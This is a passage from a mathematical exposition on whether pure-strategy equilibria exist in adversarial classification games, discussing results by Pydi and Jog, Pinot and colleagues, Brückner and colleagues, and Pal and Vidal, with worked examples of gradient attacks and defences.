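The two Gaussians have the same shape and frequency, but Pydi and Jog proved that their equilibrium doesn't depend on this symmetry. Their Theorem 8 covers inputs in d-dimensional space, with distances measured by any norm, and two classes with any distributions and any relative frequency. The classes may overlap, and their distributions may have densities, point masses or both.

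The defender chooses the region of inputs that get one label, and all other inputs get the other label. The region can be any Lebesgue-measurable set, which excludes only sets too irregular to have a well-defined volume. This gives the defender more freedom than the continuous scores of Pinot and colleagues do, so the theorem alone does not guarantee that the equilibrium classifier has a continuous score.

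The attacker chooses a new distribution for each class rather than a function, and each new distribution must be within ∞-Wasserstein distance ε of the original. If a distribution is a pile of sand, a transport plan specifies how much sand goes from each place to each other place to turn one pile into another. Each plan has a longest trip, and the ∞-Wasserstein distance is the length of that trip in the plan that makes it shortest. A limit of ε therefore means that no sand travels further than ε, apart from an amount of probability zero. More familiar Wasserstein distances use an average over all the sand, so a limit on one of them would let the attacker move a few inputs very far if he left most of the others in place.

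Under these rules, and with no penalty for moving, Theorem 8 states that:

- the two orders of play have the same value;
- some region attains the value for the defender, and some pair of distributions attains it for the attacker.

Together these give a pure equilibrium. Pydi and Jog contrast this result with the nonexistence theorem of Pinot and colleagues and attribute the difference to the penalty.

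Sion's minimax theorem cannot deliver this result, because the error rate doesn't respect averaging. Pydi and Jog use unions and intersections of regions instead. For a region B, let v(B) be the share of a class that lies within distance ε of B, which is the most that the attacker can move into B. For any two regions B and C,

v(B ∪ C) + v(B ∩ C) ≤ v(B) + v(C).

We can check this inequality one input at a time. An input that can reach both B and C counts twice on the right, while on the left it counts once for the union and at most once more for the intersection. An input that can reach only one of them counts once on each side. Set functions with this property (and some continuity) are called 2-alternating capacities, and Huber and Strassen developed a theory of them for statistical tests in 1973. Pydi and Jog showed that the attacker's reach defines such a capacity, then used the theory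 to prove that an equilibrium exists.

A different argument covers more general spaces and makes the attacker's strategy easier to picture. Suppose the two classes are equally common. The attacker pairs inputs from opposite classes that are at most 2ε apart and moves both to their midpoint. The defender can no longer tell them apart, so it gets one of them wrong. If s is the largest share of each class that the attacker can pair off this way, the value of the game is s/2.

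In the two-Gaussian example, the attacker can pair off 61.7% of each class, and half of that is again 0.309. The full shift achieves this without explicit pairing, because the shifted curves overlap by 61.7%.

This argument requires a point halfway between any two inputs. Pydi and Jog call this the midpoint property, and every space whose distance comes from a norm has it. For complete, separable metric spaces with midpoints, they proved that the game has the same value whichever player moves first, but they did not prove that an optimal region exists. They also proved that a worst pair of distributions exists when the classes are equally common. All these spaces have an approximate pure equilibrium for every δ above 0.

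In *The Consistency of Adversarial Training for Binary Classification*, Frank and Niles-Weed (2022) restate Theorem 8 for classes that have densities. They interpret it the same way, as a game in which choosing first gives no advantage.

### Why it matters whether the attacker can split a point

Theorem 8 allows splitting attacks, which can send identical inputs of the same class to different places. The theorem would be false if it allowed only attack maps.

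A small example shows this. Half of all inputs belong to class −1 and are at 0. The other half belong to class +1 and are split equally between −1 and 1. The budget is ε = 0.5 and attacking is free. The positions and masses come from Meunier and colleagues' three-point problem, but the budget is half as large and the defender may use any deterministic classifier.

The two classes can meet only at −0.5 and 0.5. The mass at 0 can reach both, the mass at −1 can reach only −0.5, and the mass at 1 can reach only 0.5.

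Suppose the defender moves first. If her classifier gives either meeting point a label other than −1, the attacker moves all the mass at 0 to that point, and the error rate is at least 1/2. If it labels both meeting points −1, the attacker moves the mass at −1 to −0.5 and the mass at 1 to 0.5. Both quarters are then misclassified, so the error rate is again at least 1/2. A classifier that labels everything −1 errs on exactly half of the inputs whatever the attacker does, so the defender-first value is 1/2.

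Now suppose the attacker moves first and may only use attack maps, so he must send all the mass at 0 to a single point. If he chooses −0.5 and moves the mass at −1 there too, that point holds 1/2 from class −1 and 1/4 from class +1. The defender labels it −1 and errs on the 1/4 from class +1. She labels the mass from 1 correctly because it is elsewhere. Sending the mass at 0 to 0.5 gives the same result by symmetry, and sending it anywhere else lets the defender avoid all errors, so the attacker-first value is 1/4.

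Since 1/4 is less than 1/2, no pure equilibrium exists, even with no penalty for attacking. The attacker can close the gap between these values by splitting the mass at 0, sending half to −0.5 and half to 0.5, and moving the class +1 masses to the same two points. Each point then holds a quarter of all inputs from each class. Whatever label the defender gives a point, she misclassifies at least a quarter of all inputs there, so her total error rate is at least 1/2.

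| Attacks allowed | Attacker moves first | Defender moves first | Pure equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| attack maps only | 1/4 | 1/2 | none |
| splitting attacks too | 1/2 | 1/2 | label everything −1; split the mass at 0 evenly |

The values in the table are the same for every budget from 0.5 up to, but not including, 1, so the example doesn't depend on the classes only just touching. Below 0.5, the classes cannot meet, and the defender can avoid all errors. From 1 upwards, the attacker can move all three masses to 0, which forces an error rate of 1/2 without any splitting.

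The example would also work without the empty space between the three points. Pinot and colleagues assume that both classes occur everywhere, which is not true here. If 1% of the inputs instead come from two wide bell curves, one for each class, the assumption holds and neither value in the first row changes by more than 0.01, so a gap of at least 0.23 remains. In the game of Pinot and colleagues, where the attacker uses maps, setting λ to zero makes a pure equilibrium possible but does not guarantee one.

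Whether the equilibrium with splitting counts as pure depends partly on the definition. The attacker could produce the same attack by tossing a coin for each input at 0 to decide whether to move it left or right. Pinot and colleagues would treat this as randomizing. Pydi and Jog define the attacker's strategy as the resulting pair of distributions, so they would count coin tosses that produce one fixed pair as a pure strategy. Under either definition the defender doesn't randomize, which is the part of the result that matters for choosing a classifier.

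The example has no pure equilibrium because half of the mass is at a single point. If the class −1 inputs are instead spread evenly between −0.01 and 0.01, an attack map can reproduce the split by sending the inputs below 0 to −0.5 and the rest to 0.5. No input moves further than 0.5, the error rate is 1/2 whichever player moves first, and the game again has a pure equilibrium.

If a class lies on a line and has no point masses, any splitting attack on it can be replaced by one that sends each input to a single destination. The attacker matches inputs to destinations by rank, starting with the leftmost of each. If the original attack moved nothing further than ε, neither does this matching. Without point masses, each position has only one rank, so the matching is a function. Theorem 8 therefore holds with attack maps alone for classes on a line with densities. This argument does not cover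 finite data sets, because they consist entirely of point masses.

Frank and Niles-Weed describe a similar result by Frank that holds in any number of dimensions, but for a different payoff. Developers usually minimize a surrogate loss, which is a function of the classifier's score, because minimizing the error rate itself is computationally intractable. If both classes have densities and the loss meets some mild conditions, the game played for the surrogate loss has a pure equilibrium in which the attack is a map. For almost every class +1 input, the optimal score attains a minimum over the points within the attacker's budget, and for almost every class −1 input it attains a maximum, so the attacker can send each input to such a point.

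### Three or more classes

With three classes instead of the two considered so far, a deterministic classifier may do worse than a randomized one, even if attacking is free and the attacker may split a class between different points. Put a third of all inputs at each corner of an equilateral triangle with sides of length 2ε, and give each corner its own class. The attacker can move inputs from any two classes to the midpoint of the side between them, but no point is within reach of all three. To protect a class completely, a deterministic classifier must assign that class to the midpoints of both sides that meet at its corner. Any two classes share a midpoint, so the classifier can completely protect only one class, and its worst-case risk is at least 2/3. A classifier that chooses between the two possible classes at each midpoint with equal probability, and otherwise answers with the class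 of the nearest corner, has a worst-case risk of 1/2. An attacker who splits each class evenly between its two midpoints can force a risk of at least 1/2 against any classifier. A deterministic defender therefore does worse moving first than moving second, so there is no pure equilibrium.

The calculation uses a condition that García Trillos and García Trillos (2025) apply to the error rate and other losses in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions*. If inputs from different classes can all be perturbed to the same point, the classifier's guaranteed probabilities of labelling them correctly add up to at most 1. In the triangle, this limits each pair of classes to a total of 1, so the defender's best option is to give every class 1/2. Two classes cannot produce such a triangle, because every conflict is between inputs from different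 classes.

Some three-class examples don't have this gap. Kim and Kwon (2026), in *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training*, place three equally common classes so that the attacker can bring all of them to one point, which forces a risk of 2/3. They give an optimal classifier that guesses at random, and claim that any optimal classifier must give each class a probability of 1/3 at that point. But a deterministic classifier that always predicts class 1 also errs on 2/3 of the inputs, whatever the attacker does, so randomizing does not lower the risk.

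*Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification with a Test-time Attacker* (2023) also gives some numerical evidence, comparing a deterministic classifier's loss with the lowest achievable loss for three Gaussian classes in the plane. The classifier matches the optimum at small budgets but has a higher loss above ε = 2.5 when the variance is 0.05, and above ε = 2.3 when it is 0.5. This is weaker evidence than the triangle, because another deterministic classifier might do better. *On the existence of solutions to adversarial training in multiclass classification* (2023) proves that an optimal classifier exists for any number of classes, but gives no general guarantee that it is deterministic.

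## Conditions on the data and the classifiers

The full shift is in equilibrium with the threshold at 0 only because the attacker incurs no penalty for moving inputs. Suppose again that the attacker incurs a penalty λ between 0 and 1, as in Theorem 1 of Pinot and colleagues. Their proof also assumes that both classes occur throughout the input space, that the classifier has a decision boundary, and that the defender can relabel any strip of inputs. If one of these assumptions fails, a pure equilibrium sometimes exists.

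### In equilibrium, the attacker does nothing

Suppose the attacker's best response to any given classifier moves some class −1 inputs into the +1 region. Each lands within ε of its starting point, which the classifier labels −1, so it lands in the attackable strip on the +1 side. The attacker has moved every class +1 input out of that strip, so the defender can relabel the points where the class −1 inputs land as −1, correcting these errors while adding almost no new ones. If the inputs land exactly on the boundary, she can lower the whole score by a tiny amount, which labels the boundary −1 and has the same effect.

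So whenever the attacker's best response moves a positive share of the inputs, the defender wants to change the classifier. In a pure equilibrium the attacker must leave the inputs alone, and this requires two things of the classifier:

- no other classifier makes fewer errors on the unperturbed inputs;
- the attacker cannot get any correctly labelled inputs to the boundary, apart from a share of probability zero.

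A classifier that meets both conditions forms a pure equilibrium with "do not attack". Pinot and colleagues do not state this rule, but it follows from their lemmas and holds wherever the classes occur. When both classes occur everywhere, every boundary has correctly labelled inputs right next to it, so every classifier with a boundary fails the second condition.

### Classes that do not overlap

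Suppose that every class +1 input is more than 2ε away from every class −1 input. The defender can give each point the score

g(x) = (distance from x to class −1) − (distance from x to class +1).

This score is continuous, and its boundary runs midway between the classes. A class +1 input that moves by at most ε is still less than halfway to class −1, so it keeps its label. The classifier makes no errors with or without an attack, and the attacker can only lose by moving an input, so the classifier and "do not attack" form a pure equilibrium for every λ. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) uses the same score, divided by a constant, to prove that separated classes allow a classifier that is both accurate and robust.

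If the classes are disjoint but less than 2ε apart, Theorem 1 still holds and there is no pure equilibrium. In equilibrium, the classifier would have to make no errors on the unperturbed inputs, since some classifier achieves this when there is a gap. But if two inputs from opposite classes are less than 2ε apart, the attacker can move either of them to their midpoint, and any label the classifier gives the midpoint is wrong for one of them. The same holds for all inputs close to these two, so the attacker can profitably move a positive share of the data.

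For example, let class −1 be spread evenly between −1.2 and −0.2 and class +1 between 0.2 and 1.2, so the gap is 0.4, with both classes equally likely. With a budget of 0.1, the attacker cannot move any input across the threshold at 0, and the equilibrium exists. With a budget of 0.5, the attacker can move the class +1 inputs between 0.2 and 0.5 and the class −1 inputs between −0.5 and −0.2 across the threshold. This raises the error rate from 0 to 0.30. Under the mass penalty with λ = 0.5, the attacker's penalized risk is 0.15.

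If he moves these inputs by the full budget, the class +1 inputs land between −0.3 and 0, where no class −1 inputs remain. The defender can swap the labels there and between 0 and 0.3, and then she makes no errors against this attack. But the new classifier mislabels 10% of each class even without an attack, and the attacker can now move another 50% across one of its three boundaries. He reaches an error rate of 0.60 and a penalized risk of 0.35, so the players are in the same cycle as with the Gaussians. (If attacking were free, the threshold at 0 and the full shift would again form an equilibrium, with an error rate of 0.30.)

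### How far apart image classes are

Yang and colleagues measured the gap in four image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10, SVHN (house numbers in street photographs) and Restricted ImageNet (a selection of classes from the photo collection ImageNet). They scaled pixel values from 0 to 1 and used the maximum norm, so the distance between two images is the largest difference in any one pixel value. For each image, they searched for the nearest training image with a different label.

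| Collection | Usual budget ε | 2ε | Smallest distance between training images | Smallest distance from a test image to a training image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

All the distances exceed 2ε, though in SVHN by only 50%. To get the SVHN figures, Yang and colleagues left out three of the 73,257 training examples, because one image appeared with more than one label and another was extremely noisy. Restricted ImageNet had three pairs of duplicates and two very noisy images.

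If the game is played on these images alone, a pure equilibrium with no errors exists once the exceptions are removed. Keeping them would change little. An exact duplicate with two labels causes one error whatever the defender does and gives the attacker no new opportunity. A near-duplicate rules out an exact equilibrium, but if only three of the 73,257 images are affected, neither player can gain more than about 0.004 percentage points by deviating.

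The theorem, however, is about all the images that each class could produce, and a sample can look separated when the classes are not. Suppose that images had only 26 coordinates, each drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and that each image were given one of ten labels at random. The classes would then overlap completely. Among 50,000 such images, the number in the CIFAR-10 training set, there are about 1.1 billion pairs with different labels, but the chance that even one of these pairs is 0.212 or less apart is only about 1%. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites 26 as an estimate of CIFAR-10's intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways in which its images vary. Real photographs are very different from random numbers, but large distances in a sample are weak evidence that the classes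 themselves are far apart.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements don't guarantee perfect accuracy on the underlying distribution. They argue that images of different classes may come close together, but so rarely that the test sets contained no such pairs. That is enough for their purpose of showing that a robust and accurate classifier exists for these test images.

Other kinds of data overlap more often. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (2021) examined 13 datasets that researchers use with decision trees. Eight were fully separated, but the other five contained examples with very similar features and different labels, mostly where the features had been reduced to yes-or-no values. Separating the classes in those five would require removing between 3% and 32% of the examples. Even in the separated datasets the gap can be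 tiny, because the study's summary counts separation at any budget of at least 0.00001.

### Whether people still recognise the perturbed images

Another way to judge the distance between classes is to ask people to label images after an attack. If an image of a horse clearly shows a deer after a change of at most ε, then horses and deer, as people see them, are less than 2ε apart.

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a CIFAR-10 network that kept 73.71% accuracy on the 10,000 test images under AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, with the usual budget of 8/255, or 0.031. Three people and the language model GPT-4 then labelled the 2,629 attacked images that the network got wrong. The researchers counted an image as valid if at least two of the four raters, or one person with high confidence,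 gave the original label. By this rule, 727 images were invalid, about 7% of the whole test set.

The people were right on about 64% of the 2,629 images. Assuming they would have recognised all the images that the network got right, their accuracy on the full attacked test set would be about 90%. Some of these images are hard even without an attack, but each person's accuracy was at least 21% lower on the attacked versions than on the originals.

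In 39% of the invalid images (about 280), most of the raters made the same mistake as the network, and the researchers describe these images as showing a clear object of the wrong class. The rest showed no clear object. The study is small, and all three raters belonged to the research team. Bartoldson and colleagues also cite experiments on high-resolution ImageNet photographs in which small perturbations fooled people, especially when the attacker had designed them against a robust network.

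An older ImageNet result looks similar but has a different explanation. In *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017), paid raters accepted the network's prediction for 22% of attacked images. Often the predicted object was easy to find in the picture, so the original label was only one of several reasonable answers. Raters could therefore accept the prediction even if the attack had not changed what the picture showed.

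The CIFAR-10 study suggests that the classes, as people see them, come much closer together than the 0.212 between actual photographs. This doesn't settle whether Theorem 1 applies, because a perturbed photo of a horse can look like a deer without being an image that any camera would produce. But it affects the payoff, because errors are counted against the original labels. A classifier that agreed with people on every attacked image would still be counted as wrong on those 280 or so.

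### When one label is always the better guess

Theorem 1 as stated has an exception even when both classes occur everywhere. Suppose that 90% of inputs belong to class +1 and follow N(0,4), which has variance 4. The other 10% belong to class −1 and follow N(0,1). At a point x, the odds of class +1 against class −1 are

4.5 · e^(3x²/8) to 1.

The odds in favor of +1 are lowest at x = 0, where they are still 4.5 to 1. The Bayes classifier therefore predicts +1 everywhere, with an error rate of 0.1.

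The classifier with constant score g(x) = 1 labels every input +1, so no attack can change its output. If perturbations carry any positive penalty, the attacker's only best response is to leave every input unchanged. The defender can't improve either, because this is already the Bayes classifier for the unperturbed inputs. The two strategies therefore form a pure equilibrium for every budget and every λ between 0 and 1. The game allows this classifier because g is continuous.

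The proof in the supplement of Pinot and colleagues does not cover this case because it assumes that every classifier has an attackable strip. The theorem holds with the added assumption that no constant classifier is optimal on the unperturbed inputs.

With the two distributions above, answering +1 everywhere is optimal whenever class +1 makes up at least two thirds of the inputs. If the classes are equally common, the Bayes classifier labels the inputs between about −1.36 and 1.36 as −1, so it has boundaries and the pure-strategy equilibrium disappears. In the two-Gaussian example, always answering with the same label is never optimal, however rare one class is, because the odds grow or shrink exponentially along the line and each label is therefore the better guess somewhere.

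The exception is most likely when one class is rare and hard to distinguish, as fraudulent payments might be. A fraud detector that never raises an alarm would be useless, and its owner would probably consider a missed fraud worse than a false alarm. In the example, the best classifier has a boundary again if missing a class −1 input counts more than 4.5 times as much as the opposite error.

### Restricting the classifier is not enough

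The proof of Theorem 1 doesn't carry over directly to linear classifiers or logistic regression. In the proof, the defender can relabel part of a strip and leave everything else unchanged. These models have only a few parameters, and changing one of them changes the predictions in many places.

The conclusion often still holds when the defender must choose from a restricted set of classifiers. In the two-Gaussian example, suppose the defender may only choose a threshold, and the attacker uses attack A, which moves the inputs in both strips across the threshold at 0. The defender can't swap the labels of the two strips, but she can move the threshold to −0.5. The region from −0.5 to 0 contains only class +1 inputs after the attack, so the error rate falls from 30.9% to 18.8%. For linear classifiers in any number of dimensions, shifting a flat boundary by ε relabels the whole strip on one side,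 and the defender gains in the same way.

A pure equilibrium can exist if the boundary cannot move. If the defender can only choose which side of 0 gets the label +1, the usual choice has an error rate of 0.309 against attack A and the opposite choice has 0.691. The defender therefore has no reason to switch, and the usual choice and attack A form an equilibrium. But limiting the defender to a few classifiers doesn't guarantee a pure equilibrium. Meunier and colleagues' three-point problem has none, even though the defender has only two classifiers.

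### Smooth convex losses

The argument that no pure-strategy equilibrium exists depends more on the payoff than on the number of parameters. An error rate depends only on which side of the boundary each input falls, so the attacker has a reason to move the inputs near the boundary across it and leave the rest unchanged. A smooth surrogate loss, such as the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−y·g(x))), also depends on how far the score g(x) is from zero.

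Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, gave conditions under which a game with such losses has a pure equilibrium. In a static prediction game, both players act at the same time. The defender chooses the weights of a score that is linear in the features of an input, and the attacker chooses new feature vectors for the training examples. Each player minimizes the sum of a loss and a penalty, and the attacker's penalty grows with the change he makes. Their Lemma 1 guarantees at least one equilibrium if:

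- each player's loss is a convex and twice continuously differentiable function of the score;
- each player's penalty is twice continuously differentiable and strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards at least as fast as some parabola;
- each player chooses from a non-empty, closed, bounded and convex set in finitely many dimensions.

Under these conditions, each player's cost is strongly convex in that player's own choice, so each player has exactly one best response, which changes gradually with the opponent's strategy. The sudden jumps between relabelled strips and new attacks therefore cannot occur, and a standard theorem for convex games gives the equilibrium.

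A small example shows what happens to the strip. Let the score be g(x) = x, and suppose the attacker moves a class +1 input from x to the point z that minimizes

log(1 + e^z) + ½(z − x)².

The first term increases the adversary's payoff whenever he lowers the score, and the second decreases it as the distance grows. His best choice satisfies z = x − 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

| Original position of the class +1 input | New position | Distance moved |
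|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.23 | 0.77 |
| 0.3 | −0.16 | 0.46 |
| −1 | −1.23 | 0.23 |

The adversary moves the input at −1 even though the classifier already mislabels it, and moves the input at 2 even though it stays on the +1 side. Since the new position increases continuously with the old one, inputs from further right fill the places that others leave. If class +1 occurred everywhere before the attack, it still does afterwards, so no strip next to the boundary contains only the other class.

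The lemma allows several equilibria. When the players' interests are not exactly opposed and each player follows a different equilibrium, the result can be very bad for both. Brückner and colleagues therefore added conditions for a unique equilibrium. The two losses must have the same curvature, the penalties must be strong enough, and the players' weights on individual examples must satisfy a technical condition. If the attacker minimizes the cost above for each example, and the defender uses the average logistic loss plus a penalty of (ρ/2)w² on a single weight w, then any ρ of at least ¼ is enough. Brückner and Scheffer had published an earlier uniqueness theorem in *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games* (2009), but Kanzow found an error in its proof, and the 2012 paper replaces it.

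If the attacker in this model wanted only to maximize the defender's logistic loss, he would be minimizing the negative of that loss, which is not convex, and Lemma 1 would no longer apply. Liu and colleagues cover this zero-sum case, but their attacker chooses a distribution near the observed data rather than a new position for each example. The average loss under a mixture of two distributions is the same mixture of the two average losses, so the attacker's payoff is linear in the distribution he chooses, whatever the shape of the loss. If the loss is also convex in the defender's parameters, and some continuity and growth conditions hold, their Theorem 11 shows that the game has the same value whoever moves first.

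Their attacker faces no penalty, but the same reasoning works with the penalties of Pinot and colleagues. If the attacker chooses a transport plan, both the loss and the penalty are averages over that plan, so the payoff is linear in the plan. Limiting each perturbation to size ε makes the set of plans compact. Sion's theorem then gives a pure equilibrium for the two-Gaussian data at any λ, provided the classifier uses a linear score with logistic loss and its weights come from a closed, bounded and convex set. A penalty on attacks therefore rules out a pure equilibrium when the payoff is the error rate, but not when it is a convex loss.

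With the score g(x) = x, a budget of 0.5 and the mass penalty with λ = 0.1, the attacker's best response is to move every class +1 input below about 1.64 by the full budget. This includes inputs that the classifier already mislabels, because lowering their scores further increases the loss. If the loss were the error rate, he would leave the mislabelled inputs where they are.

In an equilibrium of this kind, the defender cannot reduce her loss with the models available to her, but a more flexible classifier might let her lower the error rate by relabelling a region. These existence results also do not cover neural networks, whose loss is not convex in their weights. Without convexity, Liu and colleagues prove only that a defender who moves first has an optimal choice, provided her parameter set is compact. Their Theorem 10 does not guarantee that this choice is also a best response to some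 attack.

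## A locally linear game in which the gradient attack is always best

The convex games of Brückner and colleagues have a pure equilibrium because they use a smooth loss in place of the error rate. Pal and Vidal keep a payoff that counts changed labels but restrict the defender, who cannot alter the classifier and can only add the same shift to every input. One attack is then best against every shift, so a pure equilibrium follows almost immediately.

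### The rules

A fixed function f scores each input, and the sign of f(x) counts as the true label of x, so the classifier makes no errors without perturbations. In the two-Gaussian example, every input to the right of 0 would belong to class +1 by definition.

The classifier receives x + a(x) + v, where the attacker's shift a(x) can depend on the input x but the defender's shift v cannot. Each shift has Euclidean length at most ε, and the attacker incurs no penalty for attacking. Both players know f and each other's strategy, and either may randomize.

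To decide who wins, Pal and Vidal replace f near each input by its linear approximation

f_L(z) = f(x) + ∇f(x)ᵀ(z − x).

The gradient ∇f(x) lists the slopes of f at x, one for each coordinate, and points in the direction that increases f fastest. The attacker gets +1 if the sign of f_L(x + a(x) + v) differs from the sign of f(x), and −1 otherwise, and the defender gets the opposite. The approximation must be accurate within 2ε of x, because the shifts a(x) and v together can move an input that far.

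Pal and Vidal give two reasons for the constant shift. Many published defences process every input by the same rule, such as smoothing the image or rounding its pixel values. A defender also usually receives an input that the attacker has already altered, and doesn't know the original or its label.

### Which shifts protect an input

Let s be the sign of f(x), so s is +1 or −1. An input keeps its label if s · f_L(x + a + v) is not negative, which means

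s·f(x) + s·∇f(x)ᵀv + s·∇f(x)ᵀa ≥ 0.

Only the last term depends on the attack, so the attacker wants to make it as small as possible. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it cannot fall below −ε‖∇f(x)‖₂, where ‖∇f(x)‖₂ is the Euclidean length of the gradient. He reaches this minimum if he moves the input by the full budget, straight towards the linearized boundary:

a(x) = −ε · s · ∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖₂.

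This is the gradient attack, or Fast Gradient Method (FGM). If a defensive shift v withstands it, v withstands every other attack within the budget too. The shifts that do so form the robust set of x:

sgn(f(x)) · (f(x) + ∇f(x)ᵀv) ≥ ε‖∇f(x)‖₂, with ‖v‖₂ ≤ ε.

(The gradient must not be zero. If it were, the linearized score would be constant and no shift could change the label.)

Let r = |f(x)|/‖∇f(x)‖₂ be the distance from x to the linearized boundary. Dividing the first condition by ‖∇f(x)‖₂ shows that the shift v protects x if it leaves x on its own side of this boundary and at least ε away from it.

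| Distance r to the boundary | Shifts that protect the input |
|---|---|
| 2ε or more | all shifts within the budget |
| between ε and 2ε | no shift, or any shift that brings the input at most r − ε closer |
| less than ε | only shifts that take the input at least ε − r further away |

The "≥" in the condition means that an input exactly on the boundary keeps its label, whereas Pinot and colleagues count it as an error.

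The robust set is never empty, because a shift of length ε directly away from the boundary always works. The defender could therefore protect any single input, but inputs on different sides of the boundary, or near differently oriented parts of it, need different shifts.

### Why no defence changes the best attack

For any input x and defensive shift v, no attack can change the label if v is in the robust set of x, and the gradient attack changes it if v is outside that set. The gradient attack therefore succeeds whenever any attack would, so no other attack has a higher average success rate over all inputs and any random choice of v. This is Lemma 2 of Pal and Vidal.

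A strategy is dominant if it is a best response to everything the opponent might do. Neither player has one in matching pennies, and in the game of Pinot and colleagues the attacker has to change his attack whenever the defender relabels a region. In the locally linear game, the defender can raise or lower an input's score but cannot change the slope of f_L, so the direction in which the score falls fastest stays the same, and the attacker does not need to know which shift she has chosen.

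Other attacks can do as well as the gradient attack against a particular shift by the defender. If an input is 0.3 from the boundary and the defender does nothing, moves of 0.4 and 0.5 both change the label. But only the full move of 0.5 succeeds against every shift that leaves the input open to attack.

A conference reviewer of Pal and Vidal's paper found the lemma unsurprising, since the gradient attack was designed to be optimal for linear functions. That is fair, and the proof takes only a few lines. But the lemma also shows that the attack remains optimal after a defensive shift that the attacker cannot see.

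### The gradient-sign attack

The original attack used the maximum norm. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, called it the fast gradient sign method. The term s·∇f(x)ᵀa is a sum with one part for each coordinate, so the attacker can minimize each part separately. He moves every coordinate by the full ε in whichever direction lowers s·f:

a(x) = −ε · s · sign(∇f(x)),

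where the sign function acts on each coordinate separately. The term then equals −ε‖∇f(x)‖₁, where ‖∇f(x)‖₁ is the sum of the absolute slopes. The robust set becomes

sgn(f(x)) · (f(x) + ∇f(x)ᵀv) ≥ ε‖∇f(x)‖₁, with every coordinate of v between −ε and ε.

The rest of the argument does not change, so the gradient-sign attack is dominant in the maximum-norm version of the game.

Suppose a class +1 input has slopes 3 and 4, and ε is 0.5. The gradient attack shifts it by (−0.3, −0.4) and lowers the score by 2.5. The gradient-sign attack shifts it by (−0.5, −0.5) and lowers the score by 3.5. The difference in score reduction grows with the number of coordinates. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that if an input has n coordinates and the average absolute slope is m, the gradient-sign attack changes the score by εmn, so unnoticeable changes to many coordinates can add up to a large change in the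 score.

For a classifier with a linear score, the gradient-sign attack is exact. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to tell handwritten threes from sevens. With pixel values between 0 and 1 and a budget of 0.25, the attack raised the model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

### From a dominant attack to an equilibrium

The defender now only has to find the best shift against the gradient attack. Let φ(v) be the share of inputs whose robust set contains v. These are exactly the inputs that keep their labels when the defender plays v against the gradient attack, so her best response is a shift v\* that maximizes φ. Since the gradient attack is also a best response to v\*, the two form an equilibrium, in which the attacker's average payoff is 1 − 2φ(v\*).

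A maximizing shift always exists. The robust sets include their boundaries, so when a sequence of shifts converges, φ at the limit is at least as large as the limit of φ along the sequence. Therefore φ attains its maximum on the closed ball of allowed shifts.

Pal and Vidal state the theorem for a defender who draws uniformly at random from the shifts that maximize φ, a defence they call randomized smoothing. They also note that a single best shift does equally well. A random choice gives the defender the average of φ over the shifts it might produce, which cannot exceed the maximum, so the equilibrium can be pure.

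The two-Gaussian example has exactly two best shifts. It keeps the same distribution of inputs, with f(x) = x, ε = 0.5 and labels set by the sign of x. Without a shift, the 75.8% of inputs at least 0.5 from the boundary are safe. A shift of +0.5 protects all the positive inputs but only the negative ones below −1, which together make up 76.1%. By symmetry, −0.5 does equally well, and tossing a coin between the two does no better. Either shift barely helps the defender, and without an attack the +0.5 shift would mislabel the 12.1% of inputs between −0.5 and 0. These errors don't count against the shift in equilibrium, because the attacker always uses the gradient attack.

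The name "randomized smoothing" has caused confusion because it usually means adding symmetric Gaussian noise to an input many times and taking the most common answer. Pal and Vidal say in a footnote that their defence does not use such noise, and they recommend fitting the distribution of shifts to the classifier. A reviewer still thought most readers would misunderstand the claim. *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2021) later described the equilibrium defence as drawing uniformly from all allowed shifts, which is generally not a best response. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) reports simply that randomized smoothing can form an equilibrium with fast gradient methods, though it calls the model restricted.

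### Ten inputs near a boundary

Let f(x) = x₁, so only the first coordinate matters, and let ε = 0.5. Six inputs with label +1 are at x₁ = 0.3, and four with label −1 are at x₁ = −0.3. The gradient attack moves the six left by 0.5 and the four right by 0.5.

| Defender's shift | Six positive inputs after both shifts | Four negative inputs after both shifts | Labels kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
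| +0.1 | −0.1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| +0.2 | 0 | 0.4 | 6 |
| −0.2 | −0.4 | 0 | 4 |

Each input is 0.3 from the boundary, and its robust set contains only shifts that move it at least 0.2 further away. For positive inputs, that means a shift of +0.2 or more, and for negative inputs, −0.2 or less, so no shift protects both groups. The defender's best choice is any shift from +0.2 to +0.5. The attacker then changes four labels out of ten, for an average payoff of 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2.

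If the defender instead drew uniformly from all shifts between −0.5 and 0.5, she would protect the positive inputs 30% of the time and the negative inputs 30% of the time. On average she would protect three inputs, half as many as with a constant shift of +0.2.

With a linear score, shifting the inputs is equivalent to moving the threshold. A shift of +0.2 gives the same answers as lowering the threshold from 0 to −0.2. A shift cannot swap the two labels. In the first row of the table, every positive input ends up at −0.2 and every negative input at 0.2. Swapping the labels would eliminate all errors against this attack. Pinot and colleagues allow the defender to do that, but here the classifier is fixed.

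### If the defender knew more about each input

Suppose the defender could choose a different shift for each input and knew which side it came from. She could then move every input 0.5 further from the boundary, the positive ones to 0.8 and the negative ones to −0.8. The attacker could move them back only to 0.3 and −0.3, so all ten would keep their labels. This works for any locally linear classifier, because the defender can cancel the gradient attack by playing its exact opposite.

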